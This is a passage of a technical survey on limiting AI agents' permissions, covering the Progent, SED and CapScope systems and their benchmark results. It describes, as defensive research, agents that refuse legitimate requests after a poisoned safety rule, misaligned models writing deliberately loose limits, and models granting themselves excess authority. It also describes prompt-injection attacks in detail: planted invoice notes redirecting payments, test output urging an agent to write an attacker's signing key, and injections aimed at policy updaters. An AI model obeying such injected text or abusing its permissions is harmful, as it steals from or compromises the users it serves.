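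In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler version of the choice. They gave GPT-4o a task and the description of one tool and asked whether the task called for that tool. The tools came from 12 real servers, and a model had written the tasks to imply the tools without naming them. Accuracy was 96 percent for tasks that needed one tool, 86 percent for two and 72 percent for three.

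Most of the decline came from refusing tools that the task needed. The model, GPT-4o, refused 1 percent of them in one-tool tasks and 43 percent in three-tool tasks. The published figures imply that it also approved about 7 percent of the unneeded tools in one-tool tasks and 13 percent in three-tool tasks. It did better on a second set of three-tool tasks, which spelled out the required actions, so part of the problem was vague requests. GPT-4o is old, and newer models may score higher. But the test was also easier than writing caveats, because the model only had to decide whether a task needed the "pay" tool, for example, and not whether the tool could pay supplier 17 or supplier 31.

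Such matching can feed directly into the tokens. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes CAPMAS, a system that combines such matching with attenuating macaroons.

In tests from 2026, newer models also granted too little access in some cases and too much in others. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* introduced AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 tasks with human-reviewed permissions. A model reads each task, looks at the computer where it will run, and lists the files that an agent may read, change or execute. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports that frontier models withheld access that the tasks needed and granted access that they didn't need.

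Two other benchmarks test which tools or skills a model picks for itself. In *FORTIS* (2026), ten models chose among skills, which are packages of instructions with different levels of authority. The models were not told to choose the least powerful skill. Tu and Tu report that they often chose too much authority, and did so more when requests were incomplete or stressed convenience. ToolPrivBench offers a weaker and a stronger tool that can both do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that 6 of 11 agents picked the stronger tool in more than 30 percent of the benchmark's 544 scenarios. A model that chooses too much authority for itself may also give too much to a subagent, but neither benchmark tests this.

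Training seems to help. Tu and Tu trained a small model with a penalty for excess authority. The share of test runs in which it exceeded the authority the task needed fell from 4.56 to 0.79 percent, and it completed more tasks. These results are from the best of three training runs, and the test tasks came from the same simulated environment as the training tasks.

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) comes closest to the delegator's situation. It trained a main agent to choose tools and folders for its subagents. In a single illustrative case about a disputed land boundary, the agent had to divide satellite images, survey data and legal documents among three subagents. The trained model gave each one much narrower access than the untrained model did, and the task still succeeded.

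Scores for over-granting also depend on which permissions the benchmark's designer chooses to accept as correct. So far we have assumed that each subtask has only one N, the set of calls it needs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes a task in Microsoft's permission system that either of two permissions would cover. Neither permission contains the other, and neither contains a smaller one that would be sufficient. A benchmark that accepts only one of them would count the other as an error.

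### What counts as trusted input

Conseca's prototype treats file names as trusted, but an attacker who sends Alice an attachment can put instructions in its name. If Alice saves a file called "Policy note: supplier 31 may receive any amount.pdf", the generator reads the attacker's text before it writes the policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that an e-mail address could carry instructions in the same way. They would still let a developer trust addresses from a monitored domain, because the generator could then limit the agent to one team's address instead of everyone at the company. Each addition to the trusted context can make the policy more precise, but it may also let an attacker influence what the policy allows.

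Tool descriptions are a less obvious risk. Conseca and CoDA both give them to the model that writes the policy. That is reasonable when a company wrote its own payment tool, but agents increasingly use tools from outside servers, whose operators write the descriptions. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* lists tool descriptions among the untrusted inputs that coding agents treat as harmless data. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) adds project files, skill definitions and comments in source code, all of which can act as instructions. It cites attack success rates of up to 84 percent against coding editors in commercial use. A developer who lets the policy generator read a project's files to learn what the task involves therefore loses much of the benefit of setting the limits early.

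Many agents keep notes between sessions, which makes it hard to define what counts as "before" reading untrusted text. If the delegator reads a hostile invoice on Monday and saves a note that supplier 31 has replaced supplier 17, a policy generator that reads the notes on Tuesday starts from the attacker's claim. Tcpdump avoids this problem because it keeps no data from packets it parsed the day before. Even the user's request can contain hostile text if the user pastes an e-mail into it.

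### Tasks whose needs emerge from reading

An early limit can be only as specific as the trusted input. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a request such as "triage these tickets" expresses a goal, and the model has to infer which operations, recipients and documents the goal requires. In the payment example, three ordinary ways to ask for the same payment lead to very different limits:

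| User's request | Tightest limit before reading the invoice | What an injection can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay supplier 17 the 480 euros on its invoice" | exactly 17, exactly 480 | No payment to anyone else |
| "Pay supplier 17's latest invoice" | exactly 17, 0 to 5,000 | An overpayment to supplier 17 |
| "Pay the invoice in my inbox" | any of the 40, 0 to 5,000 | 5,000 euros to supplier 31 |

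These are the tightest limits that still let the agent do its job whatever the invoice contains. For the last request, the limit is the same as the root token's, so setting it early gains nothing. The model could guess a tighter limit, but then the enforcement point might refuse the real payment. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user who asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's e-mail. Conseca's generator can't read the e-mail, so it has little basis for deciding what to allow.

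A precise request doesn't always determine a fixed limit. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase", where the permitted amount depends on a balance the agent hasn't looked up yet. The balance comes from the bank and is probably safe to rely on, but a caveat with a fixed amount can't refer to it.

Setting limits at the start has another drawback in long tasks. *Lingering Authority* (2026) considers a coding agent that changes a timeout setting in one file and later has to change a second file to match. A limit set once at the start has to allow access to both files, and the agent keeps that access after it has finished with them. An injection that arrives near the end can use all the access that any earlier step needed.

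### A model with its own aims

Setting the limits before reading untrusted text does not protect against a model that was already misaligned. If a user asks it to pay the invoice in the inbox, it can write a limit that allows payments of up to 5,000 euros to any of the 40 suppliers, and then pay supplier 31. An aligned model might have written the same limit, so no one can detect the misalignment from the limit alone. A more precise request makes a bad limit easier to spot, but only if someone compares the two. Tsai and Bagdasarian avoid the problem by assuming that the agent is benevolent and at worst makes mistakes.

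An early limit restrains a model that oversteps only when it runs into difficulty. Some ToolPrivBench cases make the weaker tool fail temporarily to test whether the agent then turns to the stronger one. If the model had excluded the stronger tool at the start, the enforcement point would block the call.

If a model has unwanted aims from the start, something other than that model has to judge the limits. El Helou and colleagues designed their matching system partly for this case. A trusted program sends the user's original request directly to the authorization server, so the agent can't rewrite it on the way. A separate model there checks whether the tools the agent requests fit the task. The design still depends on the second model being accurate and having different aims from the first. It is doubtful that their aims differ if both are copies of the same model.

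## Can the model safely revise the limits after it has read untrusted text?

A model can revise its limits after reading untrusted text without gaining authority, as long as ordinary code lets it remove permissions but blocks every addition until someone else approves it. Shi, He and colleagues built a system on this rule (*Progent*, 2025). The rule suits requests such as "Pay the invoice in my inbox", where a limit set before reading has to be as broad as the root token. Once the model has read the invoice, it can narrow the permission to one supplier and one amount. But if an attacker wrote part of the invoice, the attacker may also have chosen the supplier.

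### How Progent works

Progent sits between an agent and its tools. Its policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. A condition can require an exact value, a number within a range, a member of a list or text that matches a pattern. "Forbid" rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user or, by default, send the agent the reason.

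As in Conseca, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions. During the task, a model called the updater can revise the policy. After each tool call, the updater first decides, without seeing the result, whether a call of that kind could justify a revision. This prevents an attacker from triggering a revision through the result of an irrelevant call. If the updater decides that the call could justify a revision, it reads the result, which an attacker may have written, and proposes a new policy.

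Progent checks a proposed policy update with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that the proposed policy allows and the current policy does not. If there are none for any tool, the proposed policy allows no new calls, so the update is a *narrowing* and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the update is an *expansion* and needs approval. The approver can be a person, a set of rules for particular tools, or a setting that accepts or refuses everything. Niyikiza's tokens rely on the same comparison, but their caveats are simple enough to compare without a solver.

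In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an e-mail from alice@gmail.com with the subject "TODOs for the week". The first policy allows only a search for that e-mail. To complete the to-do list, the agent must summarize the user's recent e-mails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The updater proposes adding three tools, which read e-mails, look up Slack details and send Slack messages to anyone. Because this expands the policy, it takes effect only after approval. The agent then finds that the user's Slack name is "alice", and the updater proposes allowing Slack messages only to alice. Progent applies this change at once because it narrows the policy.

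Next the agent reads the 20 most recent e-mails, one of which contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. If the updater ignores the injection, the policy doesn't change. If the updater follows it and proposes adding the tool that sends e-mail, the solver detects that this would expand the policy, and the approver can refuse the change. The agent may still try to forward the inbox, but no rule allows the call, so Progent blocks it. The agent then posts the summary to alice, which completes the task.

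The approver's job is harder than the example suggests. Separate e-mails prompted the useful expansion and the harmful one, and the solver returns the same verdict on both expansions. To tell them apart, the approver has to know that the user meant the agent to follow the to-do list and not the other messages.

### Monotonic confinement

Shi and colleagues call their guarantee *monotonic confinement*: the set of calls the agent can make never grows without explicit approval. The proof is short. Let P₀ be the first policy or the one most recently approved, and let P₁, P₂ and so on be the policies that follow it without further approval. Progent replaces one policy with the next only if the solver has shown that the new set lies within the old one, so

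A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Progent checks each call against the policy in force at that moment, so every call that runs is in A(P₀). An approved expansion starts a new chain from a new set.

This is the same induction that showed that every token in a chain stays within its root token. It has the same gap, because it doesn't show that the starting set, A(P₀), was sensible. It also holds only if every call passes through Progent. When Progent runs as a proxy in front of a finished agent product, it can't check calls to tools built into the agent.

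Some updates remove one permission and add another, such as replacing supplier 17 with supplier 31. Shi and colleagues classify these swaps inconsistently. In their overview, an update is an expansion if the new set of permissions is "strictly larger" than the old one, and a narrowing otherwise. Read literally, this makes the swap a narrowing, since neither set contains the other. Under their formal definition, it is an expansion because the new policy allows a call that the old one did not. The procedure Progent runs follows the formal definition, so the swap needs approval. An implementation that followed the overview would let an injection redirect payments without approval.

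Even under the formal definition, approving or rejecting a mixed update as a whole can leave the policy too loose. Suppose an injection gets the updater to add the e-mail tool in the same update that restricts Slack messages to alice. If the approver refuses all expansions, the restriction is lost too, and the agent can still message anyone on Slack. An attacker could exploit this to keep a policy loose. A human reviewer can remove the e-mail rule and keep the rest. A program could also immediately apply the overlap between the old and proposed policies, as Asor's draft does with tokens, and send only the additions for approval.

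### Is narrowing always safe?

Shi and colleagues treat narrowing as safe because it only removes permissions. They are right if "safe" means that the worst possible outcome gets no worse, but narrowing could still make a harmful outcome more likely.

Suppose the current policy allows payments of up to 5,000 euros to any of 40 approved suppliers. The updater reads an invoice from supplier 17, in which an attacker has planted a note that supplier 31 now handles the billing. The updater proposes allowing payments to supplier 31 only. The solver classes this as a narrowing, and Progent applies it without anyone's approval. The attacker has gained no power, since the agent could already pay supplier 31. But the agent can no longer pay supplier 17, and restoring that permission would count as an expansion.

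This could matter even if the agent ignores the note. The agent and the updater are separate calls to a model, so an injection may fool only one of them. Suppose it fools only the updater, which then limits payments to supplier 31. The agent tries to pay supplier 17, and Progent blocks the payment. Progent's default message then tells the agent to "try other tools or arguments" and continue with the user's task. A careful agent would stop and report the problem, but an agent trained to avoid giving up might look for a supplier that the policy allows. If it then paid supplier 31, the narrowing would have caused a theft that the broader policy would not have caused. Nobody seems to have tested how often agents respond this way.

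The change would also look like caution in a log, as narrow tokens do, and a misaligned updater could make it without any injection.

Injections of this kind may be more effective than the ones benchmarks usually contain. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared injections that target an unrelated outcome with injections that target an outcome close to the correct one. In one example, the user wants an announcement for a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. The first type of injection is an instruction to print "HACKED" instead, and the second is an instruction to write the same announcement with the time changed to 11.

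Gong and colleagues tested seven models and counted an attack as successful if at least one of three attempts worked. Attacks with near targets succeeded more often overall for every model, on both language tasks and agent tasks. For Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained specifically to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 3.2 percent with the usual targets to 36.7 percent with near targets that made the answer wrong. They did not test models that write policies. But changing the supplier on an otherwise ordinary invoice is a near target, so an updater that rejects every request to forward the inbox may still accept that change.

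Progent's evaluation doesn't test whether an attacker can get the model to narrow its limits to the attacker's choice. Shi and colleagues reasonably state that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the authority the task needs, such as tricking an agent into preferring the attacker's product among several valid options. They removed the closest equivalent from AgentDojo, two attacks in which the injection promotes a different legitimate hotel, arguing that an attacker who controls the source could falsify the hotel's details and even a person could not tell.

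### What the tests measured

In the main tests, Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both as the agent and to write and update the policies. They set the approver to accept every expansion, to represent a careless user. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.9 percent without a defence to 1.0 percent with Progent. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten other kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many user tasks as it did without a defence. Most of the attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

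Shi and colleagues then varied the approver on AgentDojo:

| Setting | Later narrowings | Later expansions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 39.9% |
| First policy only | None | None | 2.5% |
| Automatic denial | Applied | Refused | Slightly below automatic approval |
| Automatic approval | Applied | Applied | 1.0% |
| Human review | Applied | A person decides | 0% |

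The full system reduced the rate by 38.9 percentage points, and 37.4 of those came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it had read any untrusted text. Most of AgentDojo's requests are specific enough for an early limit to work well. Later updates reduced the rate further even when Progent accepted all of them, presumably because most removed permissions that the first policy had left open. Accepting every update also let the agent complete more tasks than it did with the first policy alone.

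Under automatic approval, Progent applies both narrowings and expansions, so the solver's result has no effect. The headline figures of 1.0 and 3.9 percent therefore measure how well GPT-4o writes and revises policies. Only automatic denial and human review use monotonic confinement. The 0 percent under human review is partly due to the test's assumption that the reviewer is security-conscious and would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients or approve a malicious address.

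Developers can add fixed rules that the updater can't override, so a fixed "forbid" rule limits what any updated policy can allow. The AgentDojo tests used fixed rules only to allow harmless tools that read information. So when updates were approved automatically, only the updater's judgement limited how much a policy could come to allow.

Only 6 percent of the policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that would have needed approval, so Shi and colleagues conclude that asking a person would be little burden. But Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after it starts. The to-do e-mail requires such a change, so it is unlike most of the benchmark. In AgentDyn, a harder benchmark, all 60 tasks require such changes, and the agent has to follow some helpful instructions from outside sources. Li and colleagues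 found that agents with Progent completed far fewer tasks there, which they attribute to the difficulty of writing accurate policies for larger sets of tools. An approver would probably also face many more requests on such tasks.

The main tests used the benchmarks' prepared attacks, which were not adapted to Progent. In a separate test, again with automatic approval, Shi and colleagues tried three attacks adapted to it. The first was an instruction to the updater to allow all tools, the second was an instruction to permit whatever the injected task needed, and the third used AgentVigil, a program that searches for effective injections. The attack success rate rose only slightly. They also tried other models as the policy writer or the agent. The rate stayed below 5 percent with every policy writer, and it fell from 6.8 to 0.5 percent when Claude Sonnet 4 was the agent. All these models date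 from 2025 or earlier.

Progent also did well in an independent test, though with a weak attack. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, ran it on part of AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both agent and policy writer. These are the averages over three runs:

| | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
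|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorized, to get the updater to permit it. It was less effective than the standard attack. The researchers suspect that the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to carry out the action, so the result may reflect the weakness of the attack more than the strength of the defence. They work for a security company and describe the results as preliminary. Narisetty and colleagues say their next experiment will test an attack that uses only authorized actions. Narrowing the limits to supplier 31 would be such an attack.

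Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on a team of one coordinating agent and six subagents, and it stopped more than 95 percent of the attacks that had worked without it. They applied one policy to the whole team, so this test doesn't show how well a coordinator would choose separate limits for its subagents.

### Harm through restriction

The attack success rate doesn't count legitimate actions that a defence blocks, and an attacker can cause such blocking on purpose. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) did this to Self-Evolving Defense (SED), a system that learns rules from successful attacks.

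*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) presents SED, a defense designed to improve with experience. After each task, a judge model reads everything the agent did. If it finds that the agent caused harm, another model turns the incident into a general rule that describes the warning signs and how to respond. On later tasks, SED adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions. In Le and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, SED cut the attack success rate against DeepSeek V4 Flash from 49.0 to 0.42 percent, and when nobody attacked the agent, it completed as many tasks as it had without SED. Unlike Progent's policies, SED's rules are advice to the model that no program enforces. They also carry over from one task to the next.

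In AgentDojo's Slack environment, Noor and Jiang planted an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent, which ran on a Nemotron model, obeyed. The judge correctly classed this as harmful, and SED wrote a rule against it. But the rule often covered membership changes in general, not just those prompted by untrusted text, so the agent then refused users' legitimate requests to add or invite people.

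Over ten repetitions with five legitimate requests each, the agent completed all 50 requests when SED had not learned from the planted attack, but only 18 after SED had learned from that single attack. In a second batch, the agent still completed 52 percent after the attack, but in both batches every poisoned repetition included at least one wrongful refusal. Unrelated tasks went as well as before and all 60 later injection attempts failed, so an operator who tracked only the attack success rate would not have noticed the wrongful refusals.

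Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct ways to corrupt SED, and all five failed. They tried to get their own instructions copied into a rule, to bury a useful rule under many others, and to make SED merge its rules into an unsafe one. They also gave the judge forged evidence of harm and split a harmful act into innocent-looking steps. The judge rejected the forged evidence in all ten cases and detected the split attack in all three. The attack that worked used a real incident, from which SED generalized too broadly.

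The attack works only if the agent follows the original injection, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 resisted the injections that Noor and Jiang tried. But SED also restricted itself without an attacker, when the judge misclassified legitimate acts, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

If SED's rules were written in Progent's policy language, a ban on membership changes would take effect automatically because it would count as a narrowing. Monotonic confinement would still hold, since it sets no minimum on what the agent can do. The damage in Progent would normally be smaller because its updates apply to a single task, whereas SED's overbroad rule still affected some requests after a long run of harmless use.

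Noor and Jiang tested two remedies. The first gives the model that writes the rule an example of a similar but legitimate request. The second has a model invent eight legitimate requests and rewrites the rule if it would block them. The Nemotron agent completed 52 percent of legitimate requests with neither remedy, 82 percent with the first and 88 percent with the second, and every injection still failed. The agent still refused some legitimate requests even when the rule was correct, because it applied the rule too cautiously.

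Progent could use a similar check and reject any narrowing that blocks a call the task is known to need. But the check could identify the payment to protect only if the user's request had named it, and in that case the first policy would already rule out supplier 31. Progent could instead send every narrowing that depends on untrusted text to the approver. But narrowings and unchanged policies make up the other 94 percent of updates on AgentDojo, so this could undo much of the reduction in reviews that made human approval look practical.

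## How much do separate grants for each subagent reduce successful attacks?

In the most direct test so far, replacing a single policy suited to the task with separate grants for each subagent cut successful attacks from 33 to 3 in 75 runs. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev ran this test on CapScope, the permission system for coding agents that they present in *Authority Is Not a String*. In CapScope, a language model proposes each subagent's grant, so the result bears on whether a model should choose the limits. But several other parts of the system also restrict the subagents, and the test doesn't show how much the model's proposals contributed.

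A shared policy must permit everything that any agent in the task needs. If one subagent reads invoices and another pays them, a shared policy also lets the invoice reader make payments, even though it is the agent most likely to encounter a prompt injection. Separate grants can withhold the payment tool from the invoice reader.

### How CapScope sets a subagent's grant

In CapScope, the host program, which runs the models and carries out their tool calls, keeps a table of permissions for each agent. Each permission covers reading files, writing files or running commands. A file permission applies to a path and everything below it, and a command permission lists the prefixes a command may start with. CapScope checks each part of a compound command separately, so an agent that may run the test program pytest can't attach a second, forbidden command to it.

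Before any agent reads the project, a separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which permissions the whole task will need and which ones the *orchestrator*, CapScope's delegator, will need for its own calls. Ordinary code checks and freezes both predictions, and the permissions for the whole task become the ceiling. As with Conseca, text inside the files comes too late to change the ceiling. A hostile file name could still influence it, but the test did not cover that case.

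When the orchestrator starts a subagent, it states the subagent's role, its subtask and the permissions it requests. Host code then completes the request. It adds read access to the repository if the orchestrator left that out, and any test or write permission that the role requires. Finally, a filter drops every permission that lies outside the ceiling. If D is the ceiling and R the completed request, the subagent's grant is

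{r ∈ R : r ⪯ c for some c ∈ D},

where r ⪯ c means that r and c allow the same kind of action and that r's scope is no broader than c's. The filter removes an excessive permission altogether, whereas Asor's draft would trim it to fit. Suppose the ceiling allows writing in the folder src. A request to write anywhere in the project then yields no write access, while a request to write anywhere in src passes unchanged.

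In CapScope, the orchestrator's calls must stay within its own permissions, but its grants only have to stay within the ceiling. A read-only orchestrator can therefore give a subagent permission to write. Niyikiza's tokens don't allow this, because a holder can't pass on authority it lacks. CapScope stops a manipulated read-only orchestrator from writing files itself, but the orchestrator can still get a subagent to write them.

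### The test runner and the patcher

Suppose a developer asks the orchestrator to fix failing tests in a program's login code. The ceiling allows the agents to read the project, write in src, and run pytest and a type checker. The orchestrator starts a *runner* to run the tests and later a *patcher* to edit the code. The runner may only read the tests and run pytest.

An attacker has planted a test file that prints an official-looking message. According to the message, a signing key has changed, and the build will work again once someone writes the new key into src/auth/keys.py. The attacker supplied the key and could later use it to forge login tokens. The runner treats the message as genuine and tries to write the key.

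CapScope blocks this because the runner has no write permission. A general list of dangerous actions would not block it, because the target is an ordinary source file. A shared policy for this task would not block it either, because the patcher has to write to src.

The runner can still repeat the message in its report. If the orchestrator believes the message, it can start a patcher to make the change, and the grant will pass the filter because keys.py is in src. The attacker might not need to fool a model, because running pytest also runs the planted test file, whose code could write the key directly. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that permitted commands can run hostile code in this way, so CapScope still needs a sandbox around those commands.

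### The experiment

The researchers tested four ways of assigning permissions:

- **No restrictions.** Every agent can use all the tools freely.
- **Fixed list.** Every agent follows the same general rules, which block familiar hazards such as files of passwords and commands that delete whole folders.
- **Shared task policy.** A policy generated from the user's request and the project's structure, before anyone reads an injection, applies to every agent.
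- **CapScope.** Each agent has its own grant under the ceiling.

The tasks were five small repairs in Python, such as fixing an off-by-one error in a date range or a discount applied in the wrong case. In every condition, an orchestrator coordinated a runner, a patcher and a verifier that reran the tests. The injections told an agent to run a utility in the project or write to a project file. Either action could be legitimate in other maintenance jobs, but the repairs needed neither. A successful attack left a marker on the disk that a normal repair would never produce.

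The researchers placed each task's injection in five locations: the README, AGENTS.md (a file of instructions for agents), a skill file, a comment in the source code, and the output of the tests. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 4 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 300 runs. All runs used the same model, Qwen3.5-Flash.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed | Mean time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
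| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 |
| Fixed list | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 |
| Shared task policy | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 |

The fixed list made almost no difference because the injected actions were ordinary operations that were not on it. The shared task policy blocked some of them because the repair did not require them. CapScope stopped 30 more attacks than the shared task policy and completed as many repairs.

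Under CapScope, agents still tried to carry out the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the host program allowed it in only 3. With no restrictions, agents must have tried in at least 47 runs, so CapScope's agents also seem to have tried less often. The paper doesn't explain this difference, and some of it may be chance.

Of CapScope's seven failed repairs, two failed because the ceiling left out a write permission that the repair needed. In two others, the runner worked out the correct edit but couldn't make it, and the orchestrator never passed it to the patcher. The last three ran out of time, though their tests were passing at the end. Few repairs therefore failed directly because of separate grants.

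The larger drawback was the added time. CapScope's median time of 208 seconds is well below its mean because five runs reached the 15-minute limit. Agents also kept trying a forbidden action in 27 of the 34 runs with an attempted attack. Because every run contained an injection, the figures don't measure how much CapScope slows an ordinary repair.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers have not tested separation designs and runtime policy checks in software repositories, where the documentation often contains real commands. CapScope's test is an exception, but it used only five tiny projects with one injection each, so the 75 runs in each condition are not 75 independent attacks. Repetition alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 33 successful attacks and 3, but the success rate for other projects and attacks could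 be well above 4 percent.

### Where the attacks entered

Most of the attacks that CapScope prevented entered through files that the orchestrator normally reads first.

| Location of the injection | Agent that normally meets it first | Successful attacks, shared task policy | Successful attacks, CapScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| README | Orchestrator | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| AGENTS.md | Orchestrator | 11 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
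| Skill file | Orchestrator | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Source comment | An agent reading the code | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Test output | An agent running the tests | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

With separate grants, successful attacks fell from 25 to 3 out of 45 runs on the three surfaces that the orchestrator encounters first, and from 8 to 0 out of 30 on the other two. Attacks like the one in the example, with a runner that reads poisoned test output, account for only 4 of the 30 prevented attacks.

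A likely explanation for the rest is that CapScope took authority away from the orchestrator. An orchestrator misled by the README could write the file itself under the shared task policy, but may have had only read access under CapScope. This is a guess, because the published counts don't show which agent carried out each attack. If it is right, most of the benefit came from permissions that the separate model call and the host code fixed at the start, and the orchestrator's choice of grants for its subagents contributed little.

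The result also qualifies the earlier claim about the payment example that blocking the delegator from using the payment tool would only slightly inconvenience an attacker. Removing the orchestrator's own access seems to help a lot against injections like the ones in this experiment, which asked for an action but did not ask the orchestrator to arrange a grant for it. But an attacker who knew how CapScope works could write an AGENTS.md file saying that every repair must also update a configuration file, so that the orchestrator includes this file in the patcher's subtask. The researchers did not test injections aimed at grants.

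All three successful attacks under CapScope came through AGENTS.md, which the host program automatically loads as instructions for the agent. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways attacks still succeed but don't say how many of the three each one explains. Sometimes the orchestrator gives a subagent more access than the subtask needs, such as write access to a folder instead of one file, and the attacker's target happens to be in that folder. In other cases, as with the invented subtask in the payment example, the injected text changes the subtask that the orchestrator writes, and the grant then includes what the attacker wanted.

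The code that completes grants by role can't correct this, because it applies fixed rules to a role and subtask description that the orchestrator supplies. An orchestrator that acts on the message about the signing key can give its next subagent the patcher role and describe the new key as part of the repair.

If an attacker fully manipulates the orchestrator, only the ceiling is certain to hold. The ceiling and the shared task policy come from nearly the same information. If they are about equally broad, the ceiling allowed the attacker's action in at least 33 of the 75 runs, since the shared policy allowed it in that many. An orchestrator that did everything the attacker wanted could then have made CapScope's result roughly as bad as the shared policy's. The difference between 33 and 3 therefore depends on the orchestrator resisting the injection, or at least failing to turn it into a grant.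 As in the expected-loss calculation, separate grants improve the average outcome but not the worst case, which the ceiling determines.

### How well models narrow grants without an attacker

CapScope's results combine the effects of the orchestrator's requests and the role-based completion, but *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark without an attacker, shows what models do when they alone choose what to grant each subagent. Twelve models each managed the same set of subagents through 41 office and engineering scenarios. The managing model decided which tools and which parts of its own workspace each subagent could use.

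At least 92 percent of the time, eleven of the twelve models followed the rule against giving a read-only subagent a tool that changes files. The models were much worse at choosing which files to grant. For every model, subagents opened fewer than half of the files they had access to, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest share at 49.2 percent. For the same eleven models, subagents used between 67 and 80 percent of the tools they were given. The extra access didn't help the subagents complete more tasks.

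If the same pattern holds for code repairs, a model can be trusted to withhold write access from a test runner but will often give the patcher write access to a whole folder, which is the over-broad grant that Bouras and colleagues describe. This would weaken the case for letting models choose the limits, because a simple rule can separate runners from patchers without a model. A model could help most by working out that the bug is in fees.py and allowing changes only there, but the tested models did worst at this.

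These scores may exaggerate the problem, because a subagent looking for a bug may reasonably need access to files it never opens. A better way to test whether a permission is needed is to remove it and see what breaks. *Aletheia* (2026) does this for permissions requested in coding-agent rules, removing one and checking whether the finished software still passes its tests.

Training can make grants more precise. *From Procedures to Permissions* trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on examples of another model delegating tasks. That model had followed written procedures that specified the tools and files for each step, but the examples left the procedures out, so the trained model had to work out the grants from the task itself. On ClawArena-Team, subagents opened 59.5 percent of the files they could access, up from 35.4 percent before training, and the share of tasks completed rose from 45.0 to 56.6 percent.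 Training the same model on two public collections of ordinary agent work lowered the share of accessible files opened to between 22 and 24 percent. Training a model only to complete tasks may therefore lead it to grant subagents more access than they need, though none of these tests included an attacker trying to obtain a particular grant.

The ceiling is also a model's prediction, and errors in it affect every agent. In the AuthBench tests, models given more time to reason still left out some necessary permissions and included some excessive ones. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* reports better results from splitting the prediction into two steps. The model first goes through the task and lists every access it might need, then reviews the list and removes any entry it can't justify. This reduced attack success for every model tested. CapScope makes its prediction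 in a single call, so adding a similar review might tighten the ceiling and further limit what a manipulated orchestrator can do.

### The missing experiment

CapScope differs from the shared task policy in several ways. The orchestrator has its own, possibly smaller, set of permissions. It requests grants for its subagents, host code completes those requests by role, and the filter drops whatever exceeds the ceiling. The fixed division of labour also matters because, although it was the same in all four conditions, only CapScope could use it to give a runner and a patcher different permissions. Bouras and colleagues measured the combined effect of these differences but did not test versions with individual parts removed.

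To measure the model's own contribution, researchers would have to keep the ceiling, tasks, orchestrator permissions and division of labour fixed, and change only who sets the subagents' grants:

| Who sets the grants | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Nobody, so each subagent gets the whole ceiling | The effect of restricting only the orchestrator |
| The orchestrator alone, without completion by role | The value of the model's own narrowing |
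| A fixed template for each role | How much of the benefit needs no model |
| The orchestrator, with completion by role | Whether CapScope's combination does better than either part |

Each version would need runs without an injection, with the existing injections, and with injections designed to get the orchestrator to grant what the attacker needs. A harsher test would replace the orchestrator with a program that always requests the grant most useful to the attacker. That would show how much protection remains when the orchestrator fails completely.

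If templates alone allowed about 3 attacks in 75 runs, the model's requests would have added little security in this workflow, whatever their effect on the success of repairs. If the orchestrator alone also did well against the existing injections but allowed around 30 attacks when injections targeted its grants, its narrowing would protect against careless attackers and ordinary mistakes but not against an informed attacker. Templates might also allow these targeted attacks, since a manipulated orchestrator could still start a patcher for the wrong edit. Detecting small differences would take more runs than CapScope's test used, because a difference between 3 and 8 attacks in 75 runs could easily be chance.

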